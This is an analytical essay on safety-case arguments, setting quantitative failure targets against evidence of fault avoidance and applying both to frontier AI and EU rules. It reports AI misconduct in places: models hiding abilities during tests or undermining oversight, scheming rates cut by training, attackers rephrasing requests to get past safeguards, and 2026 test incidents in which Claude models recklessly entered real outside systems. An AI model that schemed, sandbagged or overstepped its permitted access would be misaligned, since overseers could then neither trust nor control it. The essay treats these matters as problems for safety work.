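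Defenders of the split can point to a real difference between hardware and software. If a relay fails on 1 demand in 100, adding a second relay of the same type might reduce the pfd to nearly 1 in 10,000, because the two seldom wear out at the same time. Two copies of the same program will usually receive the same inputs and fail together, so the pfd stays at about 1 in 100. Engineers who apply the hardware formula to software could therefore calculate a pfd that is far too low. When the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour, no test could run long enough to replace the formula.

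Critics reply that analysts still need a figure for the software to calculate the risk of a whole nuclear plant. The ATLAS consortium found that analysts often use a cautious figure for software alongside best estimates for everything else, and assume that a software fault disables every copy at once. These choices alone can make software appear to dominate the plant's risk, and the company may then spend money on the wrong things. The consortium concluded that no single method can estimate software reliability accurately, and that engineers may have to combine two or more.

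The defenders have the better case when targets are very low, but many systems have targets that engineers can test, such as 1 in 1,000. The difficulty of proving 10⁻⁹ does not justify leaving out the test for these systems.

Calculating rates only for random hardware failures suits machine learning especially badly. A carmaker that did this under ISO 26262 would know how often the chip running its stop-sign detector was likely to break down, but not how often the detector would miss a stop sign while the chip was working. Missed signs are probably the greater danger, and testing on a few thousand well-chosen images could help to measure how often they occur.

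## Does evidence of fault avoidance make the failure figure more credible?

A record of careful fault avoidance can support a separate claim, as in the 2021 proposal. It can also make the failure figure more credible, but this requires a different kind of argument.

### Two legs or two branches?

Safety engineers call an argument "two-legged" if it supports one claim in two ways. For example, one leg might be a statistical test and the other a mathematical proof, both supporting the claim that a program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who doubts the test may still accept the claim because of the proof.

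The 2021 proposal has two branches, which support different claims. Both claims must be true, so neither branch can make up for a weakness in the other.

Adding a second branch to an assurance argument makes the top claim more demanding, because both branches must be true. If reviewers are 99 percent sure that a component meets its target and 90 percent sure that its developers did everything reasonably practicable, they can be only 89 to 90 percent sure of both. A second leg, which is separate evidence for the same claim, usually makes that claim easier to believe. If a test and a proof gave 99 and 90 percent confidence in the same claim, and their errors were independent, the remaining doubt would be 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so confidence would be 99.9 percent.

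Developers can use the same work to show that they avoided faults and to support the failure figure. Kläs and colleagues did something similar in 2022 when they included label quality and out-of-scope use in the failure calculation. Earlier safety cases had treated these matters only qualitatively, if at all.

### How much does a second leg add?

In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) revised a 2003 paper that had begun to quantify how diverse arguments affect confidence. They define confidence as the probability an expert assigns to a claim being true. Each leg of an argument consists of a claim, evidence and the assumptions that connect them. In their testing leg, 4,603 demands without a failure give 99 percent confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000, provided that the tests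 are independent and represent real use.

Let a be the doubt that remains if the assumptions are true, and u the probability that they are false. If the expert cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, then

doubt ≤ a(1 − u) + u

If a is 1 percent, a 1 percent doubt about the assumptions (u) doubles the total doubt to about 2 percent. More tests of the same kind reduce a but not u.

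In the stop-sign example, a was 0.0001. If reviewers thought there was a 5 percent chance that the images were unrepresentative or the labels unreliable, their confidence in the result would be 95 percent, and testing ten times as many images would not change that. If a written scope, a second labeller and a check on the source of the images convinced them that this chance was 1 percent, their confidence would rise to 99 percent. For machine learning, reducing this doubt is probably the most useful way that fault-avoidance work can support the failure figure.

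Bloomfield and Littlewood then add a proof that the program has no faults, which assumes the specification is right. In their example, a is 0.1 and each leg's assumptions have a 10 percent chance of being false. The test alone gives 81 percent confidence, the proof alone gives 90 percent, and together they give 98.1 percent if the two sets of assumptions are independent. The other rows below follow from the same formula.

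| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence with both legs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1% (independent) | 98.1% |
| 5% | 94.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 90% |

In the last row, the test adds nothing to the proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect the assumptions to be linked to some extent in practice, because an expert who learned that the tests were unrepresentative would also start to doubt the specification. The stop-sign specification links them in the same way, because its failure to mention covered signs could undermine both the developers' data checks and the final test.

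The evidence from the proof and the tests can also be linked. A single test failure disproves the claim that the program has no faults, so the proof can no longer support the argument, which then rests on the tests alone. To support the original failure figure after one failure, the testers would need about 6,635 successful demands instead of 4,603.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model of an argument with a testing leg and a proof leg. In their model, the specification and the test oracle (the person or mechanism that decides whether the program passed each test) may both be wrong. They assume that any program passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. They also assume that the tests represent real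 use perfectly, an assumption they call unrealistic. In the cases they study, the program passes both verification and every test.

A second argument leg often makes the failure figure more credible. In one example, either leg alone leaves 12 percent doubt that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000, and both together leave 4.5 percent. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4 percent.

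The remaining doubt can depend heavily on whether the oracle is wrong when the specification is wrong. In another example, there is a 20 percent chance that the specification is wrong. The remaining doubt is 0.02 percent if the oracle is always right in those cases, but 9.8 percent, more than 400 times as much, if it is always wrong. Testers often derive the oracle from the specification, so the higher figure is quite plausible.

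Littlewood and Wright also found an example in which a successful proof lowers confidence.

| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

This is because the imaginary expert thinks that a program written to a correct specification has only about a 1 percent chance of being perfect, and that an imperfect one would almost never pass verification. A pass is therefore surprising, and means that either the program is perfect or the specification is so wrong that anything would pass. After the pass, the expert's probability that the specification is wrong rises from 0.04 percent to 3.7 percent. The expert also believes that a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, so the tests lose much of their value.

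In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6 to 66.8 percent, because such a long run suggests that the oracle is missing failures. Similarly, if the stop-sign component processed 100,000 images without a miss, an experienced reviewer might suspect that an earlier version of the same model had labeled them.

Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the beliefs in these examples look unrealistic, and they do not say whether real experts would reach such results. They found no example in which adding tests to a successful proof lowered confidence, though in one case the tests raised it by less than 0.01 percentage points.

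### Believing that a program has no faults

Rushby proposes linking the two claims through the probability that a program is perfect, and this link can be written as a formula. Let q be the probability, before testing, that the program contains no fault that could make it fail in use. The program then passes n representative tests, and the claim is that its pfd is at most p.

A fault-free program is certain to pass. A faulty one has some unknown pfd. If that pfd is p or less, the claim is still true, and if it is far above p, the program would probably have failed a test. The worst case for the claim is therefore that every faulty program has a pfd just above p, and so passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule,

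confidence ≥ q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ)

The table shows how many tests without a failure are necessary for 99 percent confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000.

| Prior probability of no faults (q) | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92,000 |
| 0.1 | 68,000 |
| 0.5 | 46,000 |
| 0.9 | 24,000 |
| 0.99 | 0 |

At q = 0.5, the number of tests is almost the same as in the zero-failure formula, which uses no prior belief. Good evidence of fault avoidance that raised q to 0.9 would reduce the number by about 22,000, or 15 days of testing at one test a minute. A sceptic who put q at 0.01 would want twice as many tests as the zero-failure formula requires.

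Evidence of fault avoidance helps more when the prediction covers a long period. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, consider a program with a 10 percent chance of containing a single fault. After it has run for some period without failing, its chance of running for another 100 such periods without failing is at least 90 percent. A standard model that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand gives only 1 percent.

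Justifying q is the hard part. If nine of a team's ten earlier, similar programs had run for many years without failing, the team could argue for a value near 0.9, although ten is a small sample and some of the nine may contain faults that nobody has triggered yet. It would also help if the program were very small, or if the team had a proof or an independent analysis of the code. All of this evidence belongs in the fault-avoidance branch anyway. But Bloomfield and Littlewood report a consensus that claims of perfection are unbelievable for systems of even modest complexity.

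Developers can hardly claim any q above zero for a large learned model. If the stop-sign component misses 80 of 100,000 test images, it has faults, so q is zero and the formula gives no support at all. Even if a version missed none, the claim that it is free of faults would be weak, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, so there is no complete specification to prove it against. Developers might be able to justify a higher q for the ordinary code around the model. For example, the program that uses GPS to check whether the car is in Germany could be short enough for them to argue that it is probably free of faults.

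### From a number of faults to a failure rate

Developers who know that some faults remain can still use an estimate of their number to put an upper limit on the failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction [of software]*, showed that if a program starts with N faults, its average failure rate after a period of use T is at most N/(eT), where e is about 2.718.

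To derive this, take a fault that would cause λ failures per hour. It causes no failure in T hours with probability e^(−λT). If it does cause one, the developers correct it and it contributes nothing afterwards. Its expected contribution to the later failure rate is therefore

λ × e^(−λT)

A fault's contribution is small when λ is large, because the fault has almost certainly been found. It is also small when λ is tiny, because the fault rarely causes a failure. Setting the derivative to zero gives the worst case, λ = 1/T, where the contribution is 1/(eT). N faults can contribute at most N/(eT).

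For example, suppose a program goes into use with 100 faults and runs for 100,000 hours. Its expected failure rate is then at most 100 / (2.718 × 100,000), or about 0.00037 per hour, which is one failure in 2,700 hours. A fault that would cause a failure every 1,000 hours is almost certainly gone by then, while one that would cause a failure every 10 million hours is probably still there but adds little to the failure rate.

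The benefit of avoiding faults can be calculated from the bound, because halving the number of faults, N, lowers it as much as doubling the hours of use, T. The bound also shows how Windows XP could be fairly reliable with more than a million faults. If users reported every failure and Microsoft corrected the cause, about 1.1 billion hours of use would bring the bound down to one failure in 3,000 hours. A million computers could accumulate that use in 1,100 hours each. Meeting the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour could require about 370 million hours even with a single fault.

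The bound holds only if the pattern of use stays the same, no two faults cause the same failure, and the developers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure, without affecting the others. If they need three failures to correct a fault, the bound triples. The bound limits only the expected failure rate. With one fault at the worst rate, there is a 63 percent chance that the fault has gone and a 37 percent chance that the actual rate is 1/T, almost three times the bound.

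In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield obtain a less pessimistic bound by assuming that the logarithms of the faults' failure rates follow a bell curve, as earlier research had suggested.

Neither version suits a learned model well. It is unclear how to count the model's faults. For example, a shortage of snow-covered signs in the training data could be counted as one fault or hundreds. Retraining the model to correct one fault can also change how it responds to every other image.

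### As confident as reasonably practicable

The idea of being "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP) parallels the ALARP duty, but concerns how sure people are of a risk's size rather than the size itself. Developers who follow ACARP keep collecting evidence until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the confidence it would add.

A formula in Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, shows why this matters. If P is the probability that the safety argument is correct, then

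overall risk = P × (risk if correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if wrong)

Suppose the argument supports a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence, and that the pfd would be 1 in 10 if the argument were wrong. The overall pfd is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times the claimed pfd. Making the claim ten times stricter at the same confidence reduces the overall pfd only to 0.0010. Keeping the original claim but raising confidence to 99.9 percent reduces it to 0.0002.

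Under ACARP, a company that had reached its required confidence level would still have to run a cheap test that could make it noticeably more certain, even though the test would remove no faults. But like ALARP, ACARP is not enough on its own, because a company may be as confident as it reasonably can be and still not be confident enough. Developers still need a minimum confidence level.

### Counting the same evidence twice

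Anyone who uses fault-avoidance evidence to support a failure figure must not count the same evidence twice. Suppose a team puts q at 0.5 and its program passes 24,000 tests. The formula gives 92 percent confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000. In the worst case behind that formula, 92 percent is also the new probability that the program has no faults. If somebody records that probability in the fault-avoidance branch, and a colleague uses it as q with the same 24,000 tests, the confidence rises to 99 percent even though the team has run no more tests.

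In a real safety case, the repetition would be harder to notice. The developers might cite the test record as a sign of a good process, and then cite the good process as a reason to trust the tests. To avoid this, the team should set q before testing begins, using only evidence other than the tests. ONR's rule against counting compensating work as independent checking has the same purpose.

Partial overlap is more common. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of using both testing and static analysis to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95 percent confidence and analysis gives 90 percent. If the two are independent, the combined figure is 0.95 + 0.90 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 99.5 percent. The subtraction avoids double-counting the concerns that both methods covered. If analysis covered only concerns that testing had already covered, the figure would stay at 95 percent.

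They then multiply the 99.5 percent by the reviewers' confidence that the two methods are diverse enough. If that confidence is 90 percent, the result is 89.5 percent, which is lower than the 95 percent from testing alone. They conclude that diversity adds little in such a case, but the drop seems to come from the formula. Even if the methods overlapped completely, the reviewers would still have the testing. Counting 95 percent for that case and 99.5 percent when the methods are independent gives about 99 percent overall.

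### Can anyone calculate confidence in a whole safety case?

A full safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and several researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in the evidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of these methods in a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. For nine of the methods, they found examples that gave implausible results. The other three had no worked example suitable for adapting.

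Under one method, an argument about 21 hazards scored 0.77 for its safety claim when the evidence for one hazard was very weak, hardly lower than the 0.80 it scored when that evidence was good. Graydon and Holloway then treated 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score fell from 0.77 to 0.08. Using another method, they reduced confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 to 0.1 percent, and confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent.

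A third example concerns evidence of good process. The method rates a hazard log partly by whether different people wrote and checked it and whether there is information on their competence. A log written and checked by two engineers with long records of incompetence could earn the top rating, because those records count as information on competence. A fault-avoidance branch based on the number of documents, regardless of their content, would have the same defect.

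Graydon and Holloway also found very little evidence that the methods work. The best they found was an experiment with 31 Master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They concluded that nobody could justify relying on one of these methods to decide whether to deploy a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby published their own method in December 2025 and argue that it avoids these problems. Reviewers assign probabilities only after they have looked for objections and checked that every step of the argument is logically sound. The formula they use depends on how the claims are related. If two claims address the same concerns in independent ways, the reviewers multiply the doubts. If the claims cover separate parts of the problem, they take a weighted average, and if each claim depends on the one before, they multiply the confidences. They then multiply the result by their confidence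 in the conditions for that step, such as a complete list of hazards. With 0.1 percent confidence in the list, the NASA example would give a much more sensible result of 0.09 percent instead of 86.4 percent.

The result can depend more on the choice of formula than on the numbers that go into it. Bloomfield and Rushby apply their formulas to three claims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 percent. The most cautious formula gives 55 percent, the simple average gives 85 percent, and the formula for independent evidence gives 99.7 percent. Reviewers who disagree about whether the evidence is independent could therefore reach very different answers from the same inputs.

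Bloomfield and Rushby's reply to the example with 21 hazards is only partly convincing. They acknowledge that their weighted average, too, would barely change if one claim among many were weak, and they rely on reviewers to reject such a claim before the calculation starts. That is reasonable, but it means the protection comes from the reviewers rather than the number. Graydon and Holloway had also suggested testing whether different people reach similar figures, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby report no such tests. They acknowledge that few practitioners in earlier surveys were very enthusiastic about quantitative methods, and they offer theirs as a supplement to logical review.

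On this evidence, a calculated confidence should not be used to decide whether a system is safe enough, but it can help developers decide where to work next. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's models, an incorrect program has a 33 percent chance of passing its tests, largely because the test oracle is poor. If the developers first have to establish that the specification is clear enough to test against, the chance falls to 13 percent. The inputs are invented, but the example illustrates how checking the specification, a form of fault avoidance, can make a test result more credible without any more tests.

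## Can the two branches be applied to general-purpose AI, and do AI rules ask for them?

The developers of the stop-sign component can photograph stop signs in Germany and count the misses, but those of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, have no comparable set of situations to sample. One user asks for a recipe, another lets the model run commands on a company's servers, and a third tries to trick it into helping with a crime. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what the model can do also depends on the wording of the request and the tools it can use. The paper adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their models.

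A random sample of requests is less informative about misuse, because attackers search for the requests on which a safeguard fails. If a safeguard lets through 1 in 10,000 randomly chosen wordings of a harmful request, someone who tries 10,000 independent wordings has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker would also learn from the failed attempts.

There is no agreed failure target for the most severe harms either. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit of less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year that a system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Testers would need 46 million years of operation without such an event to show this at 99 percent confidence, according to the failure-free formula.

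Developers therefore have to argue indirectly. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, experts decide which capabilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe, and the developers test whether it has them. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developers have to write a new safety case.

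The fault-avoidance branch has its own problems. Engineers in older industries can derive detailed safety requirements from regulations and standards, but Feakins and colleagues say this is not yet possible for frontier AI. Relevant good practice is also less useful, because developers may discover some of a new model's abilities only after training it. A safeguard that worked on last year's model may not work on this year's, so a developer who copied last year's good practice could still have left out something important.

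### From a model to a particular use

Both branches are easier to apply when a general-purpose model has only one job. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a government pilot in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. Bids have no officially correct scores, so the pilot compared the new process with the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0 percent of the time, while a human and the model were inconsistent 2.8 percent of the time.

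The pilot had a defined task, a measurable failure and an acceptance limit of 5 percent, which are what a quantitative branch mainly needs. The result is weak evidence that the new process is better, because a difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid in 200. The limit was also lenient for a claim of "no worse than before", because it allowed more inconsistency than the two humans showed. The supplier can also change a model without the user's knowledge, after which the test result may no longer apply.

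A safety case for one use can miss dangers that come with the model wherever people use it. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York cover both the model and its use in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded"). They argue that safety depends on context, but that some behaviours are worrying in any context, such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining human oversight. They say developers should show with high confidence that a model does not behave in these ways, and then assess the safety risk as soon as they know where people will use it.

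This division suits the two branches fairly well. A hospital that used a model to summarise patients' notes could set a target for dangerous omissions and test the model against it on its own notes. The model's developer cannot do that for every hospital, bank and school, but it can show how it searched for behaviours such as the model hiding its abilities, what it corrected and why it did no more. The hospital would need access to that evidence because it could not inspect the training data or retrain the model itself.

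The BIG argument also has an ethical part, which neither Fraunhofer branch has. This part requires developers to argue that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's freedom to decide for themselves are fairly distributed, and that no group bears only risks. A model could meet a failure target and be as safe as reasonably practicable while its owners and users received nearly all the benefits and other people bore the risks.

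### Does ALARP help when the harm is immense?

A risk calculation multiplies probability by severity. Feakins and colleagues observe that if there is even a negligible chance that a model causes an existential catastrophe, the severity, and therefore the risk, seems infinite. They suggest using ALARP, under which a company might decide to deploy the model anyway if the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

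The arithmetic does not support this. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to it. Not deploying the model is also a safety measure with a finite cost, so the company would have to do that. It could reply that the model might prevent some other catastrophe, but then both sides of the comparison would be infinite and there would be no answer.

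A finite figure avoids the paradox but still leads to enormous sums. Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people, which is 8,000 expected deaths. A measure that halved this chance would prevent 4,000 of them. At HSE's value of £2,264,000 per death, the benefit is about £9 billion, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the company could have to spend up to £91 billion. HSE's value is for small changes in individual risk, so applying it to human extinction is questionable. But the example shows that ALARP does not make a very large harm easier to accept.

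ALARP also works only below an upper limit of tolerable risk. If a developer estimated the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 deaths at 1 in 1,000, and every further safeguard were grossly expensive, the ALARP duty by itself would permit deployment, even though the risk would be 10,000 times the illustrative limit used by Buhl and colleagues. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers have to decide how much remaining risk they will tolerate, but do not propose a figure.

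A better reason to use ALARP here is that its two basic questions can be useful even when nobody knows the total risk. A reviewer can ask what more the developer could do and why it has not done it. If a safeguard costs little and plausibly prevents serious misuse, the developer can hardly justify leaving it out by saying that the probability of catastrophe is unknown. This works less well for expensive measures, because somebody has to estimate their benefit. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to frontier AI, where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. One alternative they mention is robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many plausible futures. A developer could use it to look for safeguards that are worth having in most of those futures.

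An example from Feakins and colleagues shows how demanding the two questions can be. A model's training data contain information relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers cannot remove all of it because there is too much data, so they train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further guardrails and accept what remains. An inspector who followed ONR's guidance would ask about partial options. Being unable to remove all the information would not justify leaving it all in, and the developers would have to explain how much they could have filtered out and at what cost.

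In another of their examples, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, used a new training method to reduce a model's rate of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Scheming means secretly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. This large reduction is good evidence for a fault-avoidance branch, but there is no agreed target for judging whether the remaining rate is low enough. If the tests represented real work, a rate just under 1 percent would mean almost 10,000 cases in a million tasks.

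### Threshold arguments and guideline arguments

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* distinguishes two kinds of risk-based argument that resemble the Fraunhofer branches. In a threshold-based argument, developers estimate the remaining risk and show that it is below a limit. In a guideline-based argument, they show that they followed a safety framework and argue that any system that follows it poses an acceptable risk.

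A threshold-based argument can serve as a quantitative branch if the threshold is a probability of harm, but not all thresholds are. In one example from the library, an AI system has a "risk score" of 0.18 and the organisation's limit is 0.25. A reviewer cannot tell whether that limit is strict or lax without knowing what a score of 0.25 means in accidents or injuries. Different thresholds can also conflict, for example when one concerns the probability of harm and another the computing power used in training. According to the library, developers should justify which takes priority.

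A guideline-based argument resembles the fault-avoidance branch but differs from it by using good process as proof of an acceptable outcome, an inference that Habli, Hawkins and Kelly criticised in 2010. The argument depends on the premise that nothing built under the developer's framework can be unacceptably dangerous, which is difficult to justify. Buhl and colleagues likewise say that a safety case has to justify the framework as well as show that the developer followed it.

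The fault-avoidance branch requires a different claim, that no further measure was reasonably practicable. A developer could follow its framework fully and still leave out an inexpensive safeguard that the framework does not mention. None of the ten argument types in the library requires developers to show that they could not reasonably have done more. Anyone who builds a safety case from these templates would have to add that claim.

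The review of 112 studies on which the library is based suggests that the quantitative branch also needs improvement. Many argue that a system is no worse than some comparator without specifying how safe the comparator is or setting a numerical limit. At most a tenth connect their claims to monitoring after release.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires something close to both branches, but for "high-risk AI systems" and not for general-purpose models as such. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, be "judged to be acceptable". It also requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks they have identified "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development.

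The first requirement sets a limit but gives no number for it. Paragraph 8 also requires providers to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A provider could meet this requirement with a quantitative branch, although the Act does not specify how low the probability must be or what confidence level is needed.

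The second requirement is a duty to keep reducing risk. Read literally, it is stricter than the British duty because, like the medical device rules, it does not include cost. But paragraph 3 limits the whole article to risks that providers may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and paragraph 4 contains the phrase "an appropriate balance". A company could use both to argue that cost matters.

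This ambiguity goes back to the drafting, when an earlier version required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's approach unworkable and supported amendments that would have added reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. The final wording is softer, but paragraph 5 mentions neither. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using proportionality and ALARP to interpret "acceptable residual risk". That would bring the European duty close to the British one, but a proposal by legal scholars does not bind a court.

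Wolny and colleagues found no structured argument, in the Act or its recitals, for why a system that meets the requirements is safe. A provider could complete every step and still be unable to explain why the result is good enough. They suggest that a safety case could supply that explanation.

The 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk requirements. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. One purpose of the delay was to give companies time to obtain the necessary standards and guidelines. The Commission's copy marks no part of Article 9 as new or amended, so the two requirements in paragraph 5 remain.

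### The EU code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act. The European Commission describes the code of practice for these models as a voluntary tool that helps companies show they comply. The code's chapter on safety and security concerns only the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm to society. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

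The code requires companies that sign it to set a limit on risk, but lets them choose the limit, even a lax one. They commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk, checking each systemic risk against them, and using the results to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies have to define these criteria in advance, in measurable tiers based on what models can do. A company therefore cannot relax its limit just before a launch because the model has failed to meet it.

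In the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025), the nearest equivalent to a fault-avoidance duty is a principle about methods. Under this principle, appropriate measures "will often require" companies to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This could be a stricter standard than relevant good practice in Britain. It also suits a fast-changing field, because the required standard rises whenever somebody develops a better method.

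But the code's safety measures are meant to make the risks acceptable. A company whose model was already within its own limit could argue that it had no duty to add another cheap safeguard. The state-of-the-art principle might sometimes lead to the same safeguard, but its use of the word "often" leaves room for dispute. In Fraunhofer terms, the code has a limit that the company chooses itself and a minimum standard for methods, but no clear duty to keep reducing risk below the limit.

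### Developers' own frameworks

The companies' own safety frameworks mostly lack an explicit limit on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that frontier developers usually set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which the company must add particular safeguards. A threshold might be the ability to give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. Such a threshold doesn't limit how likely a catastrophe can be once the safeguards are in place. That likelihood also depends on how many people want such help and what else they would need.

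*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (February 2025) found that no developer had set an explicit risk tolerance in terms of probability and severity. Each company's choice of safeguards implied one, but most outsiders could not work out what it was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 4 percent for this part of its framework. The company promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word, and had no criteria for the risk that a model pursues the wrong aims.

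The frameworks also differ. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (July 2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the differences made it hard for outsiders to compare companies or check whether a model had crossed a threshold. They propose deriving common thresholds for cyber and biological misuse from expected harm, which would give a quantitative branch a target. For AI that automates AI research, they would base the threshold on the observed rate of AI progress instead.

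Some developers compare a new model's risk with a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. This resembles GAMAB, the French rule for transport systems. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can rise unnoticed. For example, if each new version may be up to 5 percent riskier than the one before, the risk could be 80 percent higher after twelve versions even though every version had passed, which a fixed limit would prevent.

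Capability thresholds create a duty to add safeguards, which usually become stricter as models become more capable, but they don't create a duty to adopt every reasonably practicable measure at every level. A company's framework might therefore not require it to use an available safeguard that is cheap and effective if its model is just below a threshold.

In the United States, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 under September's voluntary White House accord, Reuters reported on 3 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It is not yet clear whether they will include a limit on risk or a duty to reduce it, though standards for "internal controls" could well concentrate on procedures.

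| Rules | Limit on risk | Duty to keep reducing risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | Yes, "acceptable", without a number | Yes, as far as "technically feasible" |
| EU code of practice (most advanced models) | Yes, chosen by the company in advance | Partial: often the state of the art, to make risk acceptable |
| Developers' frameworks | Mostly capability thresholds instead | Partial: safeguards once a model reaches a threshold |
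| White House accord | Standards not yet issued | Standards not yet issued |

Of these, only Article 9 clearly has a counterpart to each branch, and it was written for systems with an intended purpose.

### The 2026 test incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

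Two kinds of fault contributed to the incidents. One was the misconfiguration, which was systematic because the same settings would connect a test to the internet every time. The other was the models' readiness to carry on despite the evidence. A safety case that addressed only one would have left the other in place.

A fault-avoidance branch for such tests would have had to start by specifying that no test may have a route to an outside system, whatever the model has been told. The testers could then have blocked all connections by default and asked someone who had not set up the test to check the settings. Before each run, a small program could have tried to reach a harmless outside address and stopped the test if it succeeded. During the run, a monitor outside the model's control could have checked for outgoing traffic. The developers would also have had to show that they had trained the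 models to stop when a supposed simulation began to look real, and had tested whether they did.

Anthropic would have had to explain why each missing measure was grossly disproportionate. That would be difficult for the automatic connection check, which would cost very little compared with an intrusion into somebody else's system. An accidental connection is also a foreseeable fault in any test that depends on isolation. Whether Anthropic neglected a reasonable precaution depends on which checks it already had and why they failed. For example, if it had used an automatic connection check that was faulty, the answer would depend on how carefully the check had been tested.

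A quantitative branch would have added less. If testers inspected 459 randomly chosen test set-ups and found none connected to the internet, they could claim with 99 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 were connected. But a company that runs thousands of tests could still have dozens of set-ups that were connected. The count would also be misleading if all 459 came from the same template and the next template contained the fault. After the first incident, it would be more useful to follow ONR's approach of correcting the fault and then checking every other set-up that the same people or tools had produced.

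### Commercial pressure and the decision to build

Critics of ALARP can object that it lets commercial pressure determine how safe a product has to be. Lost profit counts as a cost, so the more a company earns from a model, the harder it is to justify a delay. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a developer €1 billion in profit. At €2.5 million per prevented death and a factor of 10, the testing is necessary only if it would prevent at least 40 deaths on average. If the model became twice as profitable, the threshold would rise to 80 deaths, even if the danger to the public stayed the same.

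Competition can also keep the standard of good practice low. If every company skips an expensive test, an inspector who looks at industry practice will find that skipping it is normal. Anterola and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom if there are no common minimum thresholds.

One reply is that a delay often postpones profit rather than destroying it, and a company should count only the profit it loses for good. Much of that loss comes from customers who go to a competitor during the delay. If a regulator required the same test of every developer, that loss would largely disappear, and a measure that was impracticable for one company alone could become practicable for all. British inspectors also give official guidance more weight than industry practice, and an upper limit on risk applies however much money is at stake.

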